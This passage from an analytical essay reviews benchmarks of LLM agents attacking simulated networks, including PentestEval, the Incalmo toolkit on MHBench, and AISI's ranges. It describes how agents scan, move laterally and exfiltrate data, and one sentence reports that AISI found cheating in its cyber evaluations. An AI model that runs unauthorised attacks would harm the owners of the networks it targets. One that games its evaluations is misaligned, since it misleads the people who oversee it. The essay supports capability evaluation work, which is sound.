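| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 0 | 86% | 80% | −6 |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | +2 | 86% | 74% | −12 |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 0 | 88% | 70% | −18 |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | +2 | 84% | 62% | −22 |
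| Mean of five | 53.6% | 56.8% | +3.2 | 86.8% | 75.2% | −11.6 |

Without the knowledge base, only HexStrike-AI was noticeably better at exploiting flaws than at identifying them, by 12 points, or six testbeds. The other four agents were about equally good at both. With the knowledge base, HexStrike-AI scored 90% on both measures, and the other four exploited fewer flaws than they identified.

The results on all 70 testbeds are similar. Without the base, HexStrike-AI with both models exploited five more flaws than it identified, while CyberStrikeAI exploited four fewer than it identified with Gemini 3 Pro and one fewer with GPT-5. With the base, all four agent-model combinations succeeded at exploitation on two to 16 fewer testbeds than at identification. The best exploitation rate fell from 90% to 81% on the full set.

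The agents were mediocre at both reconnaissance and exploitation without the base, and exploitation was usually the weaker phase when they had it. These results contradict the claim that agents are good at exploitation but bad at reconnaissance.

The knowledge base itself raised TVR by 33 points on average and FSR by 18. The FSR comparison is fairly well controlled, because the agents entered exploitation with the correct identifier in both conditions. It suggests that agents often failed to exploit a flaw they could name because they didn't know a working attack. The FSR gain ranged from 24 points for HexStrike-AI to eight for NeuroSploit. According to Yu and colleagues, NeuroSploit's rigid design limits how far it can adapt an attack.

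The gain in TVR also casts some doubt on their explanation for poor reconnaissance, which is mainly that agents have trouble making sense of unstructured scan output. The scans were just as messy when agents had the base, yet the agents identified 84–90% of the flaws. Agents could apparently read the output well enough once they could match it against known software versions and other telltale features.

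The 33-point difference may instead reflect, at least in part, how few flaws the base covers. The researchers prepared background material for the 70 testbeds but do not say how many other flaws are included. If there are few others, identifying the target only requires choosing from a short list. Adding entries for thousands of irrelevant flaws would show how much of the difference remains.

### The missing end-to-end baseline

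Every FSR denominator in the five-agent comparison is 50, so FSR covers all the testbeds, including those where the agent identified the flaw itself, and not just those where the identifier was injected. For example, HexStrike-AI without the base identified 27 flaws and needed the identifier for the other 23. Its 33 successful exploits come from both groups.

Yu and colleagues do not report an end-to-end success rate, the share of flaws that an agent both identified and exploited without help. The effect of the injection is the difference between FSR and that rate. Based on the two published rates, HexStrike-AI could have identified and exploited between 10 and 27 flaws without help, so the injection raised its success by between 12 and 46 percentage points.

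One further figure narrows this down. Yu and colleagues counted 51 cases without the knowledge base in which an agent failed at reconnaissance but exploited the flaw after injection. They mention this in their comparison of the five agents. If the count covers all five, the 250 cases divide as follows:

| Without the knowledge base | Cases | Exploited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the flaw itself | 134 | 91 | 68% |
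| Agent received the identifier | 116 | 51 | 44% |
| All | 250 | 142 | 57% |

The end-to-end baseline would then be 91 of 250, or 36%. Injection raises it by 20 points, to 57%. Perfect exploitation without injection would raise it by 17 points, to 54%, because the agents could exploit only the 134 flaws they had identified. Reconnaissance is therefore the slightly larger bottleneck, but the difference is too small to mean much.

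These figures also allow a check on the ratio rule, because they include the success rate of reconnaissance. The rule gives 91 ÷ 142 = 0.64, or 64%, which is ten percentage points higher than the 54% of flaws the agents identified. The rule overestimates because the flaws that were easier to identify were also easier to exploit. The same bias probably inflated the ratios in CyberGym and AgentCyberRange.

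Even this baseline may be too low, because TVR requires the exact CVE identifier. An attacker can exploit a flaw without knowing its identifier, but an agent that found the vulnerable page and named the wrong CVE would still count as failing at reconnaissance.

The injected identifier is useful mainly to a model that remembers the entry or can look it up, and every flaw in the test was public. Yu and colleagues propose that future tests instead supply the vulnerable address, the parameter and the general type of flaw, as AgentCyberRange partly does. The agent would then have to work out the attack without being able to look it up by name.

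### PentestEval's stage scores

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack into more stages. It has 12 vulnerable web scenarios, most of which need several steps, and security experts wrote down the correct output of each stage. In the first stage, standard tools collect information and produce a profile of the target. In the remaining stages, language models gather possible weaknesses, filter out those that do not apply, decide which to attack next, write an exploit and revise it if it fails to run.

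In the stage tests, a model always receives the expert-written output of the stage before, which again prevents error cascades. Yang and colleagues tested nine models, the newest of which date from 2025:

| Stage | What the score measures | Mean of nine models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Weakness filtering | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 | 0.65 |
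| Attack decision-making | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Exploit generation | Share of exploits that achieve their purpose | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Exploit revision | Share of broken exploits made to run | about 0.6 | 0.58 |

For gathering and filtering, the overlap is the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so both irrelevant entries and omissions lower the score. On average, the models found 45% of the weaknesses the experts listed, but irrelevant entries brought their gathering score down to 0.29. The models also tended to look up flaws in the web framework and miss those in the application built on it, as most did in the scenario with JimuReport, a reporting tool with published flaws of its own.

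About half of the filtering errors came from misread version numbers. Models would decide that version 5.0.20 was outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written with inequality signs, but got it right when the same range was written in plain words. This small intervention shows that the models had the necessary information but misread the notation.

### From stage scores to completed attacks

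Yang and colleagues tested whole attacks by connecting the stages into a fixed pipeline that ran on GPT-4o, with three runs per scenario. The pipeline succeeded in 31% of runs. Multiplying GPT-4o's scores for the first four stages (0.39 × 0.65 × 0.27 × 0.27) gives about 2%, far below the 31%, so the scores evidently aren't the probabilities that each stage does its job. An attack needs only one workable route, so a list of weaknesses can overlap poorly with the experts' list and still contain the one the attack needs.

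The researchers then replaced the output of each early stage in turn with the experts' answers. The last column below shows the ratio rule applied to each step.

| Expert output supplied | Success | Gain from this step | Implied success rate of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | – |
| Weakness gathering | 50% | 19 points | 0.62 |
| Also weakness filtering | 53% | 3 points | 0.94 |
| Also attack decision-making | 67% | 14 points | 0.79 |

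Yang and colleagues call decision-making a major bottleneck and say that the largest improvement appears once they supply it. But the 67% includes the help with the two earlier stages, and the largest single gain, 19 points, came from weakness gathering. As with the nested hints in AgentCyberRange, each stage's measured gain also depends on the order in which help is added, so supplying only the decisions might have helped more or less than 14 points.

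Decision-making had the lowest score of any stage, yet its implied success rate is 0.79. This may be because the pipeline writes exploits for all the weaknesses that the model selects, so a bad ranking wastes some effort but often doesn't make the attack fail. The same mistake would do more harm to an agent with a tight budget.

When all three preparatory stages are supplied, the remaining failures occur during exploitation, which succeeds 67% of the time. If the stages are independent, perfect exploitation alone would raise the baseline from 31% to 0.31 ÷ 0.67, or 46%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 36 for perfect preparation. PentestEval therefore suggests that preparation is the bigger obstacle, at least for GPT-4o in this pipeline. In AgentCyberRange's web track, the same reasoning suggested that exploitation was the bigger obstacle. Agents in that track had to find unlisted pages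 and demonstrate a specific effect for each flaw, whereas PentestEval requires only one route to the end of an attack.

The three assisted averages that Yang and colleagues report are too low for their own counts. With only the gathering supplied, all three runs succeeded in five scenarios, and one or two succeeded in another five. That is at least 20 successes in 36 runs, or 56%, but the reported average is 50%. The counts for the other two assisted conditions imply averages of at least 58% and 72%, which are also higher than those reported. The baseline average of 31% does fit its counts. If the counts are right and the averages wrong, supplying the weaknesses raised the success rate by at least 25 percentage points.

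The 31% result was also partly aided, because every run started from the ready-made profile of the target, and it doesn't represent agents in general. Under the same conditions, PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs when human experts carried out its suggestions and in 31% with an automated helper, while two autonomous systems, PentestAgent and VulnBot, succeeded in 3% and 6%. Yang and colleagues found that such systems often did little or no weakness gathering. VulnBot was also limited to five interactions for each of its three roles, which may account for some of the difference.

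A further experiment gave the models the purpose of each step in the experts' attack, such as first logging in as an administrator and then getting the server to run the agent's commands. The nine models' average decision-making score doubled from 0.25 to 0.50, whereas asking them to reason step by step raised it only to 0.31. The models could apparently judge which weakness served a given purpose, but struggled to work out the purpose themselves. Yang and colleagues measured only agreement with the experts in this experiment, not completed attacks. Even perfect decisions added just 14 points in their pipeline, so a doubled score might add only a few.

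## Incalmo: replacing shell commands with high-level attack tasks

Hints and injected identifiers give an agent information about its target, while an abstraction layer lets it issue high-level tasks instead of shell commands. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested such a layer, Incalmo, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, on simulated company networks. Incalmo with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of 40 networks, and the best system with raw shell tools succeeded in three.

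The effect is 85 percentage points, slightly more than the 80 that Fang and colleagues got by describing flaws to GPT-4, but it is harder to interpret because Incalmo does much more than correct the agent's syntax.

### How Incalmo works

A language model does the planning. It gets a description of Incalmo's functions, the goal of the attack and some starting information, such as the network's external address range. It then chooses from five high-level tasks, which Singer and colleagues based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques:

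| Task | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Scan | Runs standard scanners to find vulnerable services |
| Move laterally | Takes over another host, using a known exploit or a password found earlier |
| Escalate privileges | Finds and runs an exploit that gives fuller control of a host |
| Find information | Searches common directories for passwords and important data |
| Exfiltrate data | Works out a route back to the attacker's machine and copies the data along it |

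A separate program, called a task agent, carries out each task. Despite the name, the standard task agents contain no language model. The one for lateral movement, for example, checks which known flaws the target has and looks for a matching exploit in Incalmo's own library or in Metasploit, a public collection of exploits. It then runs the exploit. Incalmo adds the result to the planner's prompt and requests the next task. This continues until the planner signals that it is finished or the time runs out.

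Three services support the planner and the task agents. The environment state service is a database of what the attack has found so far, such as hosts, the programs they run and passwords. The attack graph service searches this database for routes to a given host and can recommend next steps. A command-and-control service maintains the connection to infected machines and runs commands on them. The planner can query the environment state and attack graph services at any time, so it does not have to search a long transcript for earlier results.

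One of Sonnet 4's runs illustrates how little the planner has to specify. The target was a network modeled on that of Equifax, an American credit bureau that suffered a huge data theft in 2017. Sonnet 4 ordered a scan, and Incalmo found two vulnerable web servers. Infecting the first yielded nothing useful, so Sonnet 4 moved on to the second, where a search turned up passwords for 48 databases. Sonnet 4 then ordered Incalmo to take over the databases and steal their contents, and Incalmo worked out how to get the data out through a web server. Across its attacks, Sonnet 4 wrote an average of about 7,200 tokens, or a few thousand words. No attack cost more than about $15.

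### Forty simulated networks

Most earlier tests of offensive security agents involved a single machine, so Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 multi-host networks with between 22 and 50 hosts each. The researchers designed ten by hand. Two imitate the targets of real attacks on Equifax and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Others have simple layouts, such as a chain in which each host holds the password to another.

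A program generated the remaining 30 networks. For each one, it creates two to four subnets with 7 to 15 hosts each, connects them at random and opens one of them to the outside. It then places goals on 30% of the hosts in the other subnets and creates a path to each goal, choosing a random flaw or misconfiguration for every step. A separate program checks that every goal is reachable. In ten of the 40 networks the attacker has to steal data, and in the other 30 it has to gain full control of important hosts. All the flaws are publicly known, and nobody defends the networks.

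Singer and colleagues measure attacks in three ways:

- **Success:** the attacker obtains at least one critical asset, meaning one of the data files or hosts it is after.
- **Total acquisition:** the attacker obtains all of them.
- **Coverage:** the share of the steps in a reference attack that the attacker completes.

The figures of 37 and three are based on a fairly lenient standard of success. In the Equifax network, obtaining the contents of one database counts as success, whereas obtaining all 48 takes 246 steps.

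### How the agents failed with a shell

The strongest shell-based system was ExpertPromptShell, which combines an expert-written prompt with a command line on a machine with the necessary security tools. To find out why it failed, Singer and colleagues wrote a minimal list of commands for a complete attack and compared the agent's commands with it. This took so much work that they did it only for the two networks where ExpertPromptShell had performed best: the Equifax imitation and a chain of 25 hosts.

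Of the agents' commands, 47–90% were irrelevant, meaning that their tool and host did not appear anywhere in the reference attack. Typical examples were attempts to guess passwords or to exploit services that had no flaw. The agents also executed 6–41% of the tasks wrongly, for instance by running a scan with settings that could not reveal the flaws it was meant to find.

The other problem was a bloated context. In an attack on many hosts, a clue from one machine may become useful only after many commands on another, by which time it is buried under pages of output. Singer and colleagues note that systems such as PentestGPT summarize old output to save space, but that doing so can lose important details.

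In an earlier version of the study, which used models from 2024, 229 of the 235 commands that were both relevant and correct were scans that identified hosts. In the Equifax network, four of the models reached only two of the 246 steps in the reference attack (0.8%). The logs therefore show how agents got stuck near the start, but contain almost no evidence about how they would have handled the rest of the attack.

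The rule for irrelevance also relies on hindsight. Trying a few common passwords is reasonable on an unfamiliar network. It counts as irrelevant only because the designers left no guessable passwords, and a human tester's log would contain plenty of such commands too. Singer and colleagues checked by hand that the irrelevant commands did not belong to some other valid attack, so the count is a fair measure of wasted effort, though probably too harsh a measure of judgement.

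Incalmo addresses all of these problems at once. Its task agents handle execution, its short menu and attack graph service steer the planner away from irrelevant moves, and its database keeps the context short. This design is sensible for a working tool, but comparing Incalmo with a shell measures only the combined effect of these components.

### Three networks without Incalmo, 37 with it

Three of 40 networks is 7.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 2–20%), and 37 of 40 is 92.5% (roughly 80–98%), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The ratio rule gives 3 ÷ 37 = 0.08. At best, this is the combined success rate for everything Incalmo took over, not the rate for any particular stage.

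The earlier version of the study used the ten hand-built networks and six models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to Anthropic, without Incalmo the models stole only one file, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet took from the chain of 25 hosts. With Incalmo, at least one model achieved part of the goal in nine networks and the whole goal in five. The best coverage in each network rose from 1–30% to 48–100%. In the Equifax network, the four models that had completed two steps with a shell completed more than 99% of the steps with Incalmo.

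These are the best results from five attempts, a choice Singer and colleagues defend by arguing that a real attacker can try again. Individual attempts were less reliable, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Colonial Pipeline network achieved the whole goal all five times.

In another version of the study, three small, cheap models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash) achieved the whole goal in five of ten networks with Incalmo. Larger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not achieve it in any network with a shell, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole 11 of the 25 files in the chain. PentestGPT achieved nothing in any of the ten networks, even with a person typing in its commands.

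Singer and colleagues conclude that the abstraction matters more than the size of the model. The success of small models also suggests that Incalmo leaves the planner fairly little to do. In the chain, for example, the planner can repeat the same few tasks at each host: find a password, use it to take over the next host, find the data, and steal it. The ablations, which removed parts of Incalmo, all kept a language model as planner, so they do not show how much the model contributed. A script that works through the five tasks in a fixed order would be a useful baseline.

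### Taking Incalmo apart

The ablations still give a better idea of what mattered than the headline comparison does. Here is what the planner had in each condition:

| Condition | High-level tasks | Ready-made execution | Services open to the planner | Networks with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | Yes | Yes | Yes | 37 of 40 |
| Low-level tasks | No | Yes | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| No services for the planner | Yes | Yes | No | 1–5 fewer than with full Incalmo |
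| Language models as task agents | Yes | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Raw shell tooling | No | No | No | 3 of 40 |

The results for full Incalmo and raw shell tooling come from Sonnet 4, and the others come from models released in 2024, so small differences between rows would mean little. Most of the differences are not small.

**Low-level tasks.** Singer and colleagues replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw in a web server. These are similar to the steps that the task agents combine to do their work. The planner could still query the services and did not have to write shell commands, but none of the six models achieved any part of a goal in any of the ten networks. If each model had five attempts per network, as in the main experiment, that is zero successes in 300 runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than it had with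 a shell, when it managed to steal some data from the chain.

Removing the planner's access to the database and the route finder reduced performance much less. Depending on the model, Incalmo partly or fully achieved the goal in one to five fewer networks. The task agents still used both services to choose hosts and find routes, so the experiment understates how much the services contribute to the whole system.

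It is also a weak test of whether an overly long context was causing the agents to fail. The planner still received the results of whole tasks instead of the raw output of many commands, so its context presumably stayed fairly short. Resetting the context would test this more directly.

**Language models as task agents.** Here the planner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could still order the same five tasks, but another instance of the model had to carry them out with its own commands, in at most ten interactions per task. The attack failed in all three networks when language models replaced all five task agents. When only one agent was replaced, the attack succeeded in some or all of the networks, including all three when the language model handled lateral movement. Singer and colleagues also consider language models promising for scanning, privilege escalation and exfiltration, leaving out only the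 search for information. They report similar results for Sonnet 4.

The attack usually succeeded when a language model replaced one of the five agents, but never when language models replaced all five. Compounding failures are enough to explain this, even if no single task is especially hard for a language model. Suppose a language model carries out each kind of task correctly 60% of the time, the standard software never fails, and an attack needs each of the five tasks once. The attack then succeeds 60% of the time with one agent replaced, and 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time with all five replaced.

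The experiment is also poorly suited to finding a bottleneck because it removes one part from the complete system, which shows what the system can do without. To find the bottleneck, researchers would have to start with language models in all five roles and restore one ready-made agent at a time. In the example above, restoring any one agent raises success from 8% to only 13%, while restoring all five raises it to 100%, so there would be no single bottleneck.

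The limit of ten interactions may also have contributed to the failures. Singer and colleagues set it to contain costs, but it is tight for a job such as searching an unfamiliar machine.

### Was abstraction the bottleneck?

In a statement quoted in Security Boulevard's *And Now, LLMs Don’t Need Human Intervention to Plan and Execute Large* (2025), project leader Brian Singer credits Incalmo's success to an "abstracted 'mental model'" of network attacks and the available actions. On this reading, the models could already plan an attack but struggled with the details of the command line.

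The main evidence for this is the low-level condition, which gave the models correct commands, working exploits and access to the services. The models still made no progress, so bad syntax and missing exploits cannot have been their only obstacles. The number of possible actions cannot have been the whole problem either, because 19 actions is far fewer than an agent can type into a shell.

But the high-level tasks were not sufficient on their own. The planner had the same five tasks, and presumably the same mental model, when language models carried them out, and it failed in all three networks. In these experiments, the models needed both high-level tasks and reliable execution. (That applies to particular models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 later succeeded in some of these networks without the toolkit.)

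A high-level task also contains its designers' knowledge of how to carry it out. For example, the software for finding information includes knowledge of where people tend to leave passwords and how to recognize one. In the low-level condition, the planner could read a file, but it had to know which file to read. That condition took away both the ability to think in larger steps and the designers' knowledge of what each step involves, so either may explain why Incalmo helped.

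It also made the attack longer. Suppose an attack consists of six tasks with five commands each, and the agent chooses correctly 90% of the time. The probability that it gets all 30 commands right is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. If it only has to choose the six tasks, with the same accuracy, the probability is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, which narrows the gap, but recovering takes time, and runs in the ten-network experiments ended after 75 minutes. Running the low-level condition with a much longer limit would show how much of its failure comes from the number of decisions.

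Replacing the shell might even be partly responsible for the zero. Models have seen an enormous amount of shell usage in training but none of Incalmo's 19 actions, and they had no shell to fall back on when those actions proved awkward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's slightly worse result fits this explanation, although the difference is a success in one network. Adding Incalmo's exploits to an ordinary shell as extra programs would be a fairer test of what the exploits contribute, because the models would keep the shell.

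There is some evidence that the exploit library mattered less than one might expect. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the standard agent for lateral movement, it had to take over hosts by itself, and the attack still succeeded in all three networks. However, the planner had already picked the host, and the scanning software had checked it for flaws. In a similar condition, Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the vulnerability, and it too could often exploit it.

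None of the ablations tests how closely Singer and colleagues fitted Incalmo to MHBench. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. The 30 generated networks do not resolve this question because, although their layouts differ, they seem to share a limited set of flaws, and a library that covers that set covers all of them. If a network can be entered only through a flaw missing from the library, the standard task agents have no exploit to run, however good the plan is.

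The 85-point effect therefore applies to networks for which Incalmo has the right tools. A separate team could test how much of the effect remains on other networks by building some around known flaws that Incalmo's designers had not considered and running both systems on them. Incalmo's performance would probably drop more than that of an agent that writes its own commands, but nobody can tell from MHBench how much more.

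### Why a capable planner left such bad logs

Sonnet 4 succeeded in only three networks with a shell, but it planned well enough to succeed in 37 with Incalmo. Someone who read only ExpertPromptShell's logs would probably have concluded that the models could not plan, because in some cases nine out of ten commands had nothing to do with the attack.

An error cascade may account for much of this. A scan with the wrong settings can report that a vulnerable server has no flaws. An agent that believes the report has nothing useful to try, so it guesses passwords and tries to exploit services that aren't vulnerable. If one bad scan leads to 19 such commands, the log contains one execution error and 19 irrelevant commands, which makes irrelevance look like by far the bigger problem even though fixing the scan would eliminate it. The count of correct commands fits this explanation, since the agents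 had found the machines but hardly ever identified their vulnerabilities.

Incalmo also makes many bad choices impossible, though the planner's judgement may be as poor as before. For example, guessing passwords is not one of the five tasks, so a planner that would have wasted an hour on it has to do something else.

Models still make some bad choices with Incalmo, but those choices waste less effort. In the Equifax run, Sonnet 4 infected a web server that didn't advance the attack, but this detour took very few decisions. In a shell, it could have taken dozens of commands, any of which could have gone wrong, and their output would have filled up the context.

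Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving a shell agent a hint: one correct scan result, including the flaws on each server. If most of the irrelevant commands then disappeared, the bad scans had caused them. If the agent kept guessing passwords, its judgement was already poor, and Incalmo's short menu had hidden this.

Incalmo's failures suggest that the planner has weaknesses. In the three networks where it did not succeed, the attacker had to scan from outside, break in, and then scan again from inside to find hidden machines. The planner did not seem to account for how scan results depend on where the scan is run. In other networks, it obtained one critical asset and stopped, even though the attack graph service could have shown it further routes. Singer and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained few examples of attacks planned with attack graphs.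 Agents with a shell rarely got far enough to make either mistake.

To reduce such failures, Singer and colleagues propose giving the attack graph service data on which parts of a network can reach which others. That would probably raise Incalmo's score, but by moving more of the planning from the model into the software.

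## The same networks with later models and no toolkit

Incalmo's effect was large partly because the models did so badly with a shell, so the effect should shrink as models improve. Readers can check this against a comparison on the imitation Equifax network that Anthropic published in January 2026. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with a shell and with Incalmo, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, with a shell. The shell ran on Kali Linux, a free operating system that includes the standard penetration-testing tools.

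| Phase | Sonnet 3.5, shell | Sonnet 3.5, Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5, shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the targets | Never scanned the network; gave up | One scan task, finished in seconds | Scan finished in about two minutes |
| Identifying a flaw | Not reached | Done by the software | Recalled a known flaw |
| Breaking in | Not reached | Done by the software | Wrote a working exploit |
| Taking the data | Not reached | 48 databases | At least two databases |

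Given a shell, Sonnet 3.5 searched the files on its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped. Sonnet 4.5 identified the web application from the scan and recalled the flaw used in the 2017 Equifax breach. After breaking in, it found login keys on the web server and used that server to reach databases it could not contact directly.

Sonnet 4.5 managed this in only two of five trials (95% confidence interval roughly 5–85%). It is also unclear how much data it took. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic as claiming that the model can steal all of the simulated personal data, but the comparison lists "2+ database files".

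The pass-or-fail scores alone do not show that Sonnet 4.5 is the better attacker. If each model had five trials with a shell and the two were equally good, there would still be a 22% chance that both successes in those ten trials went to Sonnet 4.5. The phases each model reached are stronger evidence, since Sonnet 4.5 completed the whole attack and the other model never found the network.

### Did Sonnet 3.5 already have the strategy?

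Anthropic infers from the toolkit run that Sonnet 3.5 could do the strategic reasoning but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems on its own. Yet in the same comparison, Anthropic describes Sonnet 3.5 with a shell as lacking "strategic direction". Both statements can be true if the model plans well only when something else handles the details. But the toolkit's design may also have determined most of the strategy.

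Incalmo leaves few decisions to the planner on this network. A single request to take over a web server covered both identifying the flaw and exploiting it, so Anthropic shows the same transcript line for both phases. The order of the tasks is also nearly fixed, because an attacker must take over a host before searching it and find data before stealing it.

Even a planner that chose tasks at random might make some progress. Suppose an attack needs five tasks in a fixed order, and a wrong choice from the menu of five only causes delay. Each step then takes five tries on average, so the attack takes 25. A random planner would take longer than this because it would also have to choose hosts, and it would be unlikely to work through 48 databases systematically, as Sonnet 3.5 did. Sonnet 3.5's systematic work on the databases is therefore some evidence of planning, though of a fairly simple kind.

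Incalmo's low-level condition, which replaced the five tasks with 19 small actions, is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's inference. If Sonnet 3.5 had the strategy and lacked only technical skill, these ready-made actions should have helped it a great deal, but it achieved nothing with them in any of the ten networks. The actions might have left out some technical knowledge, such as where to look for passwords, but then "strategy" means little more than choosing the next task from Incalmo's list.

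The other half of the inference is that Sonnet 3.5 lacked the technical ability. Anthropic writes that the model could not build a working exploit at all, but its run with a shell ended before it had anything to exploit. Because of this error cascade, the run doesn't show whether the model could have built one.

Other runs suggest that Sonnet 3.5 had at least some of the ability. With a shell, it had stolen a file from the chain of 25 hosts, so it could find and enter a machine on an easier network. It could also take over hosts with its own commands when Incalmo handled the other steps. Neither result shows that it could have written the Equifax exploit, which is harder than logging in with a password it had found, but it is too strong to say that it could not.

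Researchers could test the inference more directly by giving Sonnet 3.5 a shell and graded hints, starting with the address of the web server, then adding the name of the flaw, and then a working exploit. If the model completed most of the attack with the address alone, its main problem was a misunderstanding at the start of the task. If it failed even with the exploit, it could not plan the rest of the attack in a shell, regardless of how it performed with Incalmo.

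### Where the toolkit still matters

Anthropic's comparison changes the model and the toolkit, but covers only three of the four combinations:

| | Shell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 3.5** | Gave up during reconnaissance | Took all 48 databases |
| **Sonnet 4.5** | Succeeded in 2 of 5 trials | Not reported |

Without the fourth result, Incalmo's effect on Sonnet 4.5 is unknown. Incalmo could raise the model's success rate on this network by at most 60 percentage points, because the model already succeeds in 40% of trials without it. It is also unclear why Sonnet 4.5 failed in the other three trials, because the phase-by-phase account describes a successful one. Starting new runs from inside the web server would show whether the model usually fails before or after the break-in.

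The Equifax network was also one of the more favourable ones. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), the company ran its models on nine of these ranges with a shell and left out Incalmo because the models had become more capable. On five of the nine ranges, no model obtained a critical asset in any of its five trials.

The nine ranges seem to come from the ten networks that Singer and colleagues built by hand. With Incalmo, models from 2024 achieved at least part of the goal in nine of those ten. If the ranges are the same, the older models did so in at least four of the five where Sonnet 4.5 failed. The toolkit probably still provided something that Sonnet 4.5 lacked on those ranges, even though the model succeeded without it on the Equifax network.

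The system card concludes that specialized toolkits become less necessary as models improve. That describes the trend fairly, but some of the progress may be specific to one piece of software. The system card highlights Sonnet 4.5's results on the Dumbbell networks, where no earlier model had succeeded. These networks have 30 hosts, half of them web servers running a vulnerable version of Apache Struts, the same web framework that attackers exploited in the Equifax breach.

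A model that knows this framework's famous flaws has an advantage on both kinds of network. Replacing the flaw with an obscure one, while keeping the layout the same, would show how much of the improvement depends on recall. Real attackers can also exploit famous flaws on unpatched systems.

In a later system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first Claude model to solve one of its network challenges unassisted, counting a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. These were separate CTF challenges, and the card's cyber evaluations include no results for the Incalmo ranges, so they do not show how the model would perform on those networks without the toolkit.

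### The Last Ones

The best public record of how later models perform on a long network attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's tests differed from Anthropic's. They used a different range, The Last Ones, and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A complete solution required all 32 steps, whereas one stolen asset was enough on the Incalmo ranges. AISI also did not compare runs with and without an attack toolkit, so its results don't show what a toolkit would have added.

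| Model | Reported | Complete solutions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the May figures from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported an earlier count of two of ten for GPT-5.5.

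Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes completed the Equifax attack, never finished the range in AISI's earlier tests, which included five runs with the full 100 million tokens.

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or 220 steps in total, and its three complete solutions account for 96 of them. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6. One explanation is that a difficult stretch just past the middle stops most attempts, while the rest of the route is fairly manageable. The step counts of individual runs would show whether the failures cluster there. If they do, giving the model the result of that stretch might raise its success rate a lot.

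AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching them. A month later, the newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

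The rise from three to six solutions on The Last Ones could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals (roughly 7–65% and 26–88%) overlap heavily. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. Neither range had active defenders. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so later models may also have become better at finding shortcuts.

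### How a diagnosis expires

A bottleneck is specific to a combination of model, scaffold and task. Improving one ability changes the value of help with all the others, as in the three-stage attack from the worked example. The old model succeeds at reconnaissance with probability 0.5, at finding the vulnerability with probability 0.8 and at exploiting it with probability 0.2. If a new model succeeds at exploitation with probability 0.9 but is otherwise no better, baseline success rises from 8% to 36% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9).

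| Stage supplied | Effect for the old model | Effect for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 8 points | 36 points |
| Finding the vulnerability | 2 points | 9 points |
| Exploitation | 32 points | 4 points |

The new model is as good at reconnaissance as the old one, but help with reconnaissance now raises its success rate by more than four times as much. Supplying stage k raises success by P/pₖ − P, where P is baseline success and pₖ is the success rate of that stage. If the other stages improve while pₖ stays the same, P rises and so does the effect. A team that measured an effect of eight points on the old model and postponed work on reconnaissance would have to reverse that decision.

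A test of 18 models by the consulting firm Booz Allen suggests that toolkits can still make a large difference for some recent models. In *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), each model attacked a defended company network from its own machine without added scaffolding. Claude Mythos scored highest, at 80. Claude Sonnet nearly matched it when the firm added an attack harness, software that supplies tools, memory and feedback. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies this model as Sonnet 5, which had scored only 13 without the harness.

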